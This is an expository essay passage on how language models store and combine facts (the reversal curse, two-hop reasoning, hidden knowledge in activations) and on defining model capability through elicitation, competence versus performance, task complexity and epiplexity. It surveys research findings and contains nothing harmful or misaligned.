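One of the simplest deductions is to reverse a statement of identity. If the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne, then Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models make this deduction. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and other models on facts about invented celebrities, whom no model could have read about before, and worded each fact in 30 different ways.

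When the largest GPT-3 model was trained on facts with the description before the name, it supplied the name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1 per cent of the time. When the name came first in training, it was right 50.0 per cent of the time in the trained direction and zero per cent in reverse. In reverse, it gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. Training on other facts in both orders didn't help. Yet a model can easily reverse a statement that is in its prompt.

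GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time, even with ten tries. The researchers treat this result as tentative because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data.

The training procedure explains much of the asymmetry. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that learning to predict the next token in "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B after A, but not A after B. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues addressed this in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) by training models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. Their models did far better on reversal questions.

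Such a fix might teach the model one fact that it can use in either direction, or it might just teach it a second fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found evidence that the model learns a second fact. They hid words in the training sentences and had models fill them in. With one version of this method, accuracy on reversed facts about fictional celebrities rose from near zero to 45.0 per cent, and with another, on a different kind of model, to 86.4 per cent. Accuracy fell to zero if the training never hid the word that the reversed question asked for. Inside the models, the activations for a fact and for its reverse were far apart, as if the network had stored two entries. The analysis tested only for simple linear relations, so it could have missed a more complicated link.

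In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training text, but no reversed facts. A model with a billion parameters went from almost no correct reversals to 50 per cent. They also proved, for a very simplified one-layer network, why this can work. Training tends towards the simplest set of associations that fits the sentences. With forward facts alone, that set scores all the candidate names equally in the reverse direction, but with the extra sentences it scores the right name highest. The proof assumes that the network represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites, so it builds in some of what the network has to learn. But the added sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, so the original facts were enough to support the reversed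 answers, and ordinary training had failed to make them available.

Whether the GPT-3 model knew the reversed answer depends on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues describe a common practice of counting a fact as known if a model completes one wording of it correctly. By that standard, the model knew the missing answer, since both wordings state the same fact. The answer is also an implicit belief. Under Sartwell's definition, the model knew neither the answer nor the original fact, because belief⁺ requires confidence in everything that follows from what is believed. Austin's definition gives the same result, since the reversed statement is about as relevant as a consequence can be.

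### Two facts and one answer

The facts about Russ and Hay come from Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They invented 693 such pairs of facts and fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on all of them. For 450 pairs, the training also included the combined question and its answer, to teach the models to combine facts. They then tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243.

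The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly. They usually answered questions that combined two facts if they could write out the intermediate step ("Russ is married to Hay"), but did no better than chance if they had to answer at once. One possible cause is that a network computes in layers, so it has to look up the first fact in an earlier layer than the second. But the models still failed when the facts were forced into that order.

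The models did combine two made-up facts when both had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also often combine one made-up fact with one from pretraining. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often correctly answer the question "Who created Kevin's favourite programming language?"

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied why models that know two facts can fail to combine them. They trained small networks from scratch on artificial facts, using all of the individual facts but only some of the combinations. The networks learned to answer new combinations if the second fact had served as a second step during training, but otherwise stayed near chance. In the failed cases, the lower layers looked up the intermediate entity correctly. But the upper layers had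 mostly learned to turn a finished answer into output, and training had never required them to use that second fact to get from one entity to another. Running the signal through the same layers twice largely removed the problem.

A model can also fail a two-step question because of how it learned the first fact. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, taught models a changed fact about a real entity, for example that a person is now a citizen of Japan, and asked for the head of state of that person's country. The models could repeat the new fact at least 97 per cent of the time, but they answered only about 30 per cent of the two-step questions correctly, compared with 51 to 54 per cent when both facts came from pretraining. Shi then replaced the activations at the words for "her country" with those the original model produces when it reads "Japan". In one model, this raised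 accuracy from below 30 per cent to about 55, so the second step worked once it had the right input. Shi's training method, which teaches the model to represent the phrase that way from the start, reached 62 to 71 per cent. Because that extra training taught the models something, its success doesn't show that they knew the answers beforehand.

Models can fail to combine facts even when the facts are in the prompt, so storage isn't the only obstacle. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years and three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. Models with 8 billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion tokens, got about 50 per cent right, where guessing would get 33.3 per cent. Balesni and colleagues' models did well with facts in the prompt, but they had also been trained on two-step questions.

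Results with real-world facts are harder to interpret, because the answer may appear in the training text. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might have seen her name near "United States" often enough to guess. They exclude questions where this could have happened. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, instead wrote new questions unlikely to appear anywhere, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Answering immediately, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent of the two-step questions and 34 per cent of the three-step questions right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31 and 7 per cent. The early failures therefore did not reflect a fixed limit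 on what language models can do without writing out intermediate steps.

Under the implicit-belief definition, the model again already knew the answer to the question about Russ's spouse. Under Sartwell's definition it did not, because a model that believed⁺ the two facts together would also believe what they jointly imply. Under the justified-belief definition, the result depends on the test. Fierro and colleagues let Llama-3 write out its reasoning as justification, and a model allowed to do that here reaches the right answer and can defend it. If the tester measures the model's confidence before it has written anything, there is no belief to justify.

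### Facts that a model encodes but does not state

In the two-step experiments, the model has to work out the missing answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked instead, in *Inside-Out*, whether a model stores more facts in its parameters than it expresses in its answers. They pair each correct answer to a question with each plausible but wrong one, and define the model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score.

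The score can be external or internal. An external score uses the probabilities the model gives to the answer's tokens, or to the word "True" when it is asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a simple classifier trained on the model's activations for other questions, whose answers were labelled correct or incorrect. If the internal score ranks answers better than every external one, the model has hidden knowledge.

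One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Google's model Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent. Two of the six candidate answers were correct, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model's probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of these pairs, and the classifier did so in all eight. In 1,000 attempts the model never produced "Volvo Buses", though it sometimes produced "Volvo".

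Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the internal scores showed on average 40 per cent more knowledge than the best external ones. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. In 9 per cent of questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The share falls to 7.2 per cent when counting only those questions where the model also gave the true answer a probability below 1 per cent.

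Knowledge here means recognising an answer, which is easier than recalling it. The classifier also learned from labelled examples what a correct answer looks like inside the network, so its success is partly due to that training. The knowledge was also of limited use. When the classifier chose among the model's own 1,000 answers, accuracy rose from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. It reached 32.0 per cent only when the researchers added the true answer to the list.

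A model with a perfect internal ranking knows the missing answer by Gekhman and colleagues' definition. It also knows the answer by Williamson's definition if the knowledge bank is something inside the network, but not if the bank consists of what the model asserts. By Austin's definition, it probably doesn't know the answer, because the fact does little to help it make correct statements. Sartwell's definition can't be applied because the study left out related facts. Linguists would call this a gap between competence and performance. If further training led Gemma to answer "Volvo Buses", the answer would be new in its output, but we would have direct evidence that Gemma had already encoded it. For the birthplace of Russ's spouse, we have evidence only that the model had encoded the two facts from which the answer follows.

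## Capability: what it takes to say that a model can do something

Gemma never answered "Volvo Buses", but whether it could have depends on what "could" means. People keep abilities they aren't using, so a woman who can swim still can while she sits at her desk. Philosophers have tried for over a century to say what makes statements about ability true, and one proposal applies fairly well to language models.

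### Succeeding when one tries

According to that proposal, someone can do something provided she would do it if she tried. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) adapts the proposal to AI. They argue that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and they define trying so that it requires no intentions or desires.

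They define a language model as its architecture and parameters. The prompt and the method of choosing tokens are background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone examines a vase. On this view, changing the prompt can change what the model does, but not what it is capable of.

The word "reliably" excludes luck. A program that picks every token at random has some chance of printing a proof of any theorem, but nobody would say it can prove theorems. Reliable success isn't enough either. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake because he has memorised the labels of these particular vases. He might fail with other vases. Similarly, if a user tells a model to answer 57 to whatever follows, and then asks for 23 plus 34, the correct answer is no evidence that the model can add.

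The requirement that the model be trying deals with these cases. A model's output counts as an attempt at addition if adding the numbers explains it better than any other activity would. A tester can check this by changing the input. If the model is trying to add, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and replacing "plus" with "the sum of" should not. The model told to answer 57 gives the same answer to both sums, so it isn't trying to add. Nor is a model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60, because its answer may change when only the wording does. But a model that sometimes drops a carried digit can still be trying to add.

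The tester then gives the model many problems under several sets of conditions and discards the outputs that were not attempts to solve them. If the remaining answers are reliably right under at least one set of conditions, the model has the capability.

Harding and Sharadin give no figure for "reliably", so their analysis doesn't determine how often a model must be right to count as able to add. The threshold depends on the ability, and for a harmful one such as producing hate speech, a single instance may be cause for concern. They also warn that a high success rate is weaker evidence if the tester had to discard most of the outputs.

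### What prompts and fine-tuning show

On this account, worked examples in a prompt mostly make a model more likely to try the intended task, while an instruction to think step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. Either can reveal a capability the model already had, because the definition requires only that the capability would appear under some set of conditions.

This standard is generous because the requirement of trying excludes prompts that give away the answer but allows prompts that teach the method. Suppose a prompt explains the whole method of column addition, and the model follows it correctly. Its answers change with the numbers and not with the wording, so it counts as able to add, even if it could not have added without the explanation.

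Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so Harding and Sharadin count the result as, strictly speaking, a different model. They still accept fine-tuning as indirect evidence about the original. If a model learns a task with very little computation compared with its original training, the original probably had the ability already. They think reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences determine the reward, mostly changes how often a model tries to do something and, for most capabilities, leaves its chance of success when it tries unchanged. A chatbot trained this way seldom produces hate speech, but a clever prompt or a little more fine-tuning can make it do so again.

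### Objections from philosophy

J. L. Austin pointed out in 1956 that a golfer may miss a short putt he could have holed. A person can have an ability, try to use it and fail. Harding and Sharadin's version avoids this objection because it requires only that attempts succeed reliably.

Another objection concerns obstacles, since someone who can break vases can't break one wrapped in enough padding. The usual reply is that she keeps her general ability to break vases but lacks the specific ability to break this one now. Harding and Sharadin similarly say that a model behind a perfect content filter can still produce hate speech, but that the system made up of the model and the filter cannot.

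Keith Lehrer's 1968 objection is harder to answer. He imagined a man with such a horror of red sweets that he can't bring himself to take one. The man would succeed if he tried, yet it seems wrong to say that he can take one. Similarly, a model might be trained so effectively that no prompt ever gets it to attempt hate speech. It may still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, but most people would say that the training had removed the ability.

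Harding and Sharadin reply with an amendment that other philosophers had proposed for people. It requires some practically available action that would typically lead to success if the person tried it. This also helps with the case of a nervous dancer who stumbles whenever she tries to dance but dances well if she only tries to follow the music. Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as doing it.

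The amendment gives the right result for the perfectly trained model, but it makes ability a matter of degree. A language model normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so someone has to decide how much probability counts as being able to produce a text. Researchers who compare models before and after reinforcement learning set a fixed budget for sampling and search, and call what a model can produce within that budget its accessible support.

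### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, which is her knowledge of grammar, from her performance, which is how she actually speaks. Performance also depends on memory, distraction and slips of the tongue. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that fair comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction.

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. Performance can overstate or understate competence. A student who cheats may do well on an exam, and a nervous student who knows the subject may do badly. Psychologists allow for both possibilities when they study people. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who study language models almost always allow only for the first,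 so they suspect that good scores come from tricks but accept bad scores as evidence that the model lacks the competence.

In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as the people or better.

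Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, suspects a similar double standard in linguistics. Linguists dismiss a person's grammatical mistakes as performance, but may expect a model to be almost perfect before crediting it with competence. He argues that if temporary interference inside a network causes some of its errors, it may be reasonable to discount those too. And if people's performance is a closer guide to their competence than Chomsky's followers believe, people's errors should count in judging their competence.

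There is some reason to treat the two differently. A person can often correct a slip when she has more time, which suggests that she knew the rule. Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that extra time doesn't help a language model, because it always computes the same probabilities from the same text, and that its failures therefore show a lack of competence. He is right about a single prediction by an ordinary model, but extra computation helps when a model writes out intermediate steps, as in the questions about Russ and Hay.

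Some experimental networks can repeat an internal computation before they produce a word. Millière and Rathkopf describe one that had to complete a sentence by naming what was too big, when someone had put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars. After a few repetitions the network favoured "jars", but after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". The case for hidden competence depends on demonstrations like this one, because without them a model's defender could blame any failure on the test conditions.

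Millière and Rathkopf also object to the assumption that a model must add as people do to be competent at addition. For them, a general method is enough, however strange, but a giant table of memorised sums is not. Harding and Sharadin are more lenient about memory. They say that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase, it would be fair to say he could detect forgeries. A network that had memorised all million sums of two numbers up to 999 would pass their behavioural test, yet Millière and Rathkopf would deny that it was competent at addition. The two verdicts are compatible, because Harding and Sharadin's test would cover only those sums, while Millière and Rathkopf are judging addition in general.

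### Probabilities and prompted answers

A researcher can test whether a model has learned English grammar by asking it which is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". She can also check which sentence the model gives the higher probability. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, used both methods on six models, including two versions of GPT-3.5. Their four tasks ranged from predicting the last word of a sentence to comparing the grammar of two sentences.

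The probabilities nearly always gave better results than the answers to questions, and the two measurements agreed less as the questions moved further from plain next-word prediction. These models are several generations old, and the prompts contained no worked examples, so we can't infer from these results how large the gap is in current chatbots. The study still shows that a model can give wrong answers about a rule of grammar while its probabilities follow the rule.

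Hu and Levy suggest that a model's probabilities could count as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. This distinction works well for grammar, where a sentence's probability is close to what the linguist wants to measure. It works less well for the Volvo question, because Gemma's activations held knowledge that its probabilities mostly did not show.

### Present, latent or absent

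Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who proposed what they call the "Master Key Hypothesis", define capability with a threshold:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q,p}\left[m(\mathcal{M};q,p)\right] \ge \tau$$

A capability is present if the model's average score over many questions and prompts is clearly above a baseline and small changes in wording make little difference to the score. It is latent if researchers can bring it out by prompting the model or by steering it, which means altering its activations while it runs. It is absent if the model would need training to acquire it.

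The result depends on which prompts go into the average. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested a base model, Qwen1.5 14B, on school mathematics problems. It got 16.0 per cent right when the prompt asked only for the answer and 77.3 per cent when the prompt encouraged step-by-step reasoning. An equal mix of the two prompts would average about 47 per cent. The model would then count as having the capability if the baseline were 25 per cent, but not if it were 50. Harding and Sharadin would consider only the better prompt and conclude that the model can solve most of these problems.

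It is easier to show that a capability is latent than that it is absent, because a single method that elicits it is enough to show it is latent, but an untried method might still work, however many have failed. Balasubramanian and colleagues met this problem in models whose mathematics had improved greatly with post-training. Prompts alone could not get the same improvement from the base models, but steering recovered part of it without any training. They concede that their definitions are incomplete, and suggest that a better definition would depend on how well researchers can isolate a capability inside the network.

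### Where showing ends and teaching begins

A tester who wants to see whether a model can add three-digit numbers might start by rewording the question, which gives the model no information about arithmetic. Putting a few solved sums in the prompt would show the model what kind of answer to give, and perhaps something of the method. Fine-tuning on ten solved sums would adjust the parameters a little, while fine-tuning on 100,000 might teach addition to a model that had never encountered it. The most extreme case is training a network from scratch, as with the clock arithmetic networks.

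Neither a change in parameters nor the number of examples reliably separates teaching a model a new skill from bringing out one it already has. A prompt leaves the parameters unchanged, but it can contain an entire textbook, which supplies far more information than fine-tuning on ten sums. The same ten examples could bring out an old skill in one model and teach a simple new one to another.

The speed of learning is more informative. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes fine-tuning a language model on pairs of medical terms and identifier codes. The best predictor of fast learning was whether the pretrained model already had some knowledge of the pair that didn't reliably appear in its answers. The paper cautiously suggests that fine-tuning strengthened weak associations instead of creating new ones. It treats learning a fact as a process that happens at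 some rate, so there is no sharp line between reminding the model of a fact and teaching it one.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much fine-tuning teaches in bits. Since a latent ability and a missing one may give the same score before training, they record the loss on each training answer just before the model trains on it, and compare the total with what the finished model would need:

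$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

The excess description length (EDL) is the general information that training has added. It is the sum of ℓᵢ − L_test over the training answers, where ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th answer and L_test is the finished model's average loss on unseen examples. When loss is in bits, an answer with a probability of one half has a loss of one bit. Suppose that four training answers have losses of 6, 3, 2 and 1 bits, and that the finished model averages 1 bit per unseen answer. The training losses total 12 bits, and four answers at the finished model's average would total 4, so the EDL is 8 bits. If the answers were coin flips, the loss would be about one bit per answer before and after training, and the EDL would be close to zero because there was no pattern to learn.

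A small EDL is good evidence that an ability was latent only if the task would require a lot of information without the model. For example, a stranger's birth month takes fewer than four bits to state, but a model that learns it has still learned something new.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues made a good assistant, LIMA, by fine-tuning a language model on only 1,000 examples. They concluded that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. This is the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means fitting a model to what its users want.

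Other researchers supported the hypothesis by adapting models with changes to less than one per cent of their parameters, or with only a carefully written prompt. In 2025 Ye and colleagues applied the argument from small training sets to reasoning problems. Critics, including Raghavendra and colleagues in 2024 and Lambert in 2025, replied that scores on many tasks keep rising with much further training. They argued that a little training should have been enough if the capability had already been there. Nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capability" precisely enough to settle the disagreement.

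Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restate the hypothesis without either word. They define the complexity of a task T at a score δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score, and write it C(T_δ). If the program can also use a model with parameters θ, the length needed is C(T_δ | θ). The difference is the information that the model contains about the task:

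$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

Without a language model, a program that solved 90 per cent of school mathematics problems would have to handle English, planning and arithmetic. If it could call a language model, it might need little more than a prompt. In this form, the hypothesis is that many tasks that are complex on their own need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

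Prompts, changed parameters and training examples all become parts of a program, so researchers can compare their sizes in bytes. This also solves the problem of the prompt that explains column addition, because the length of the explanation counts as information the model lacked.

Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote programs and measured those. They tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and both sizes of Olmo 3 on mathematics, translation and instruction following. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes produced strong results on some tasks. But with pretrained models, scores typically levelled off only when the programs reached megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter achieved the same performance.

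Zhou and colleagues were therefore partly right, since a pretrained model can contain most of what it needs to do well, but their critics were right that getting the best scores out of it may take much more. The small figures are firmer than the large ones, because a working program of 151 kilobytes proves that 151 kilobytes are enough, while a program of one gigabyte doesn't rule out a shorter one. The measurements also leave out the work of finding the program, so a short program may still be hard to find.

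Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide how short a program has to be for the adaptation to count as superficial. Suppose a base model needs a one-megabyte program to reach some score, but only a 500-byte program after post-training. A researcher who sets the limit at ten megabytes would say that post-training brought out an ability the model already had. Another researcher, who agrees with both measurements but sets the limit at one kilobyte, would say that post-training created a new ability.

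## Compression: whether training can yield more than the data contain

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure information by the length of a program, an idea from the mathematics of compression. The same mathematics supplies an argument against new abilities, but the argument relies on theorems that assume an observer with unlimited time. According to these theorems, no fixed procedure can put out more information than went in. A trained model is the result of running a fixed procedure on its training text, so anything the model can do would seem to have been in the text or the procedure already.

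### Predicting text and compressing it

Morse code gives the common letter E a single dot and the rare letter Q four symbols, so ordinary English messages come out short. In 1948 Claude Shannon worked out the best possible code lengths. If something has probability P, its code should take

$$\log_2\frac{1}{P} = -\log_2 P \ \text{ bits}$$

A token with a probability of one eighth should take three bits. Apart from the unit, this is the loss that pretraining reduces.

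To send a text this way, the sender and the receiver need identical copies of a language model. The sender runs the model on the text so far, gets a probability for every possible next token, and transmits enough bits to identify the actual next token. The receiver runs the same model and gets the same probabilities, so it can decode the bits. They repeat this until the end of the text. With arithmetic coding, the whole message is at most about two bits longer than Shannon's total. Better predictions give a shorter file, so training a model to predict text is the same task as training it to compress text.

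A receiver who has no copy of the model needs one as well, and it may be enormous. In the principle of minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the length of the model therefore counts too:

$$L(x) = \min_{H}\left[L(H) - \log_2 P(x \mid H)\right]$$

Here x is the data, H is a candidate model, and L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the model. The last term is the number of bits needed to state the data using the model. A complicated model is worth having only if it saves more bits on the data than are needed to state the model.

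The Kolmogorov complexity of some data x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. A million digits of pi look random but have low complexity, because a short program calculates them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. But nobody could prove this for a particular sequence, since Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a system of axioms cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above a certain limit.

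### A table and a rule

Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 sums, each with one of 113 possible answers. Each answer takes about 6.8 bits to state, so the full table of answers takes about 87,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes. A Python program that prints the same table needs fewer than 60 characters, or under 500 bits.

On the full table, a learner that stored every entry would get the same perfect score as one that had found the rule. The difference shows only on entries that were missing from training. Suppose that the training data are a random 30 per cent of the pairs, or 3,831 sums:

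| What the learner has | Bits needed for the answers | Correct on the training pairs | Correct on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of answers | About 26,000 | 100% | About 1%, by guessing |
| A list that treats 5 plus 7 and 7 plus 5 as one entry | About 22,000 | 100% | About 30% |
| The rule | Under 500 | 100% | 100% |

The examples alone don't imply the rule. There are 113 to the power of 8,938 ways to fill in the missing entries, and every one of them fits the training pairs perfectly. A learner picks out the rule only if it favours short descriptions, and a real network may memorise the examples long before it succeeds on the rest, as in grokking. The learner's preference for simplicity determines the missing answers, so training can yield more than the examples contain. The answers were "in the data" only if that preference counts as part of the data.

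### Why computation seems to add nothing

Enlarging a blurred photograph of a number plate can't recover the digits if two different plates would have left the same blur. Software can fill in plausible digits, but the result carries no more information about the car than the blur did. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality:

$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W)$$

W is the real number plate, X is the photograph, and Y is whatever the software makes from the photograph. I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing one thing saves in stating the other. For a language model, W could be any fact about the world, X the training text, and Y the trained model. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) applies the inequality to learning in this way. If a coin fell in an empty room and no text depends on how it landed, no amount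 of training will help a model say which side came up.

Kolmogorov complexity obeys a similar rule, in which c is a small constant:

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$$

A trained model can be at most slightly more complex than its training text and training program combined.

These limits also apply to achievements that nearly everyone would call new. If an open mathematical problem has a proof in a formal language that a computer can check, a short program could find a proof by trying every string of symbols, shortest first, until one passed the check. Given the problem and the checker, the first proof it finds has a tiny Kolmogorov complexity, however long and ingenious it is. By this measure, the solution adds almost nothing to the question, which is the puzzle about deductive closure restated in terms of information. But the measure doesn't include the time needed to find the proof. If the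 shortest proof has 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 96, the program might have to try about 10 to the power of 1,982 strings.

### What a limited observer can learn

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reply that a theory of learning should account for how much time the learner has. They describe three results of the standard theory as apparent paradoxes because each conflicts with experience of training models. The first is that deterministic computation adds no information, yet developers improve models by training them on text generated by other models. The second is that the total information in data doesn't depend on the reading order, yet language models predict English better left to right than right to left. The third is that no predictor can beat the process that generated the data, which suggests that a model can learn only simple things from data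 generated by a simple process.

Their solution is to consider only programs that can give the data a probability within a time limit T. Among these, they choose the program with the shortest total description:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

$$S_T(X) = |P^*| \qquad\qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right]$$

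X is usually a whole dataset. S_T is its epiplexity, the length of the best program, which measures how much structure an observer with this much time can find. H_T is its time-bounded entropy, the number of bits that remain unpredictable with that program. Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program gives every sequence the same probability. A string that repeats 01 endlessly has little of either.

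Pseudorandom generators show why the time limit matters. These programs stretch a short secret seed into a long stream of bits that look random. By Shannon's measure, a million bits generated from a 256-bit seed contain at most 256 bits of information. But an observer with limited time and no seed can predict each bit barely better than by guessing, so the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as cryptographers believe.

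Deterministic computation can thus create apparent randomness for such an observer. The corresponding proof about structure is much weaker. It shows that some data exist whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of their length, but the base-two logarithm of a trillion is only about 40. The claim that computation can create large amounts of structure therefore depends mainly on experiments.

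### Reading structure from a loss curve

Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks of many sizes and estimate how much information the best one absorbed. The simpler of their two methods records the loss on each training example just before the network trains on it, and subtracts the finished network's loss on the same example:

$$|P| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right)$$

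Z_i is an example, P_i is the network just before it trains on that example, and P_M is the network after all M examples. On a graph, the sum is the area between the loss curve and its final level. The area is small for an easy pattern, where the loss falls to its final level at once, and large if the loss keeps falling for a long time. Donoway and colleagues' excess description length applies much the same calculation to fine-tuning. Here too, coin flips give a result close to zero.

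Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the loss-curve method is not rigorous, because subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't give a bound. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes their more careful method. A student network generates numbered candidate texts, and a teacher network that is training on real data selects one for the student to train on. Anyone who has the untrained student and the list of selected numbers can repeat the student's training without the teacher or the data. The numbers take few bits when the two networks nearly agree, so the list records roughly what the student had to learn. The loss-curve method usually gives estimates several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank datasets in the same order.

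Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Networks had to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the loss quickly fell to its minimum, so the data had little epiplexity or entropy. Under rule 30, the networks made no progress, so all the information in the data was entropy. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling as the networks used more compute, which indicates a lot of epiplexity. The programs that generate the three datasets are almost identical and do the same amount of computation, so neither a program's length nor its running time determines how much can be learned from its output.

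They also compared web text, chess games and small grey images by training models of up to 160 million parameters on as many as 5 billion tokens of each. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least. Over 99 per cent of the information in the images was unpredictable detail. For larger datasets, they used published equations that relate loss to the amounts of data and parameters. With unlimited compute, their formula gives about 90 billion bits of epiplexity, or 11 gigabytes, for a trillion tokens of text, which is around 3 per cent of the text's total description length. A trillion tokens of 32-by-32-pixel images have about 5 billion bits. These figures rely on the loss-curve method, so the comparison between text and images is more trustworthy than either number.

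### More than the process that made the data

A mystery writer can choose the culprit first and plant the clues afterwards. A reader who wants to predict the culprit's name has to reason from the clues, which the writer never had to do. Finzi and colleagues took this example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and built two experiments around the same idea.

In one experiment, a program ran rule 30 for four steps on a row of 32 cells. A network then had to predict the final row from the starting row, with up to five of the starting cells hidden. Five hidden cells leave 32 possible starting rows, and the network's loss settled at five bits, the theoretical minimum. The compute it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as one would expect if the network tried every possible starting row and eliminated those that didn't fit. The researchers inferred this strategy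 from the loss and did not examine the network's internal workings.

The other experiment used sequences of eight symbols, in which each symbol determined the odds for the next. The network received only part of the table of odds. To predict well, it had to use the odds it was given and estimate the rest from the sequence. Its final loss matched the theoretical value for doing both. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when all or none of it was. The program that generated the sequences looked up odds but never estimated them, so the network had learned a method that the program did not contain.

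The order of the data can have a similar effect. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final position, or as the final position followed by the moves. Working out the position from the moves is easy, but inferring the moves from the position is hard. The harder order, with the position first, gave both a higher loss and a higher estimated epiplexity. After fine-tuning on 50,000 examples, models trained in that order did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and much better at judging which side was ahead.

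Conway's Game of Life suggests how predicting the results of a simple rule could require a complicated program. An observer with enough time can apply the rule over and over. One with less time would do better to learn which patterns stay still, which travel across the grid and what happens when they collide. A description of all this is longer than the rule itself. Finzi and colleagues define a system as emergent if both observers need programs of about the same length to predict one step, but the observer with less time needs an ever longer program to predict many steps as the grid grows. They have not proved that the Game of Life meets this definition.

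They offer an experiment with rule 54 as evidence that some systems do. Some networks predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others wrote out 16 of the 64 rows, ending with that one. With limited compute, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as compute increased. Beyond a threshold, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, and both the total description and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because these networks had learned to apply the rule itself.

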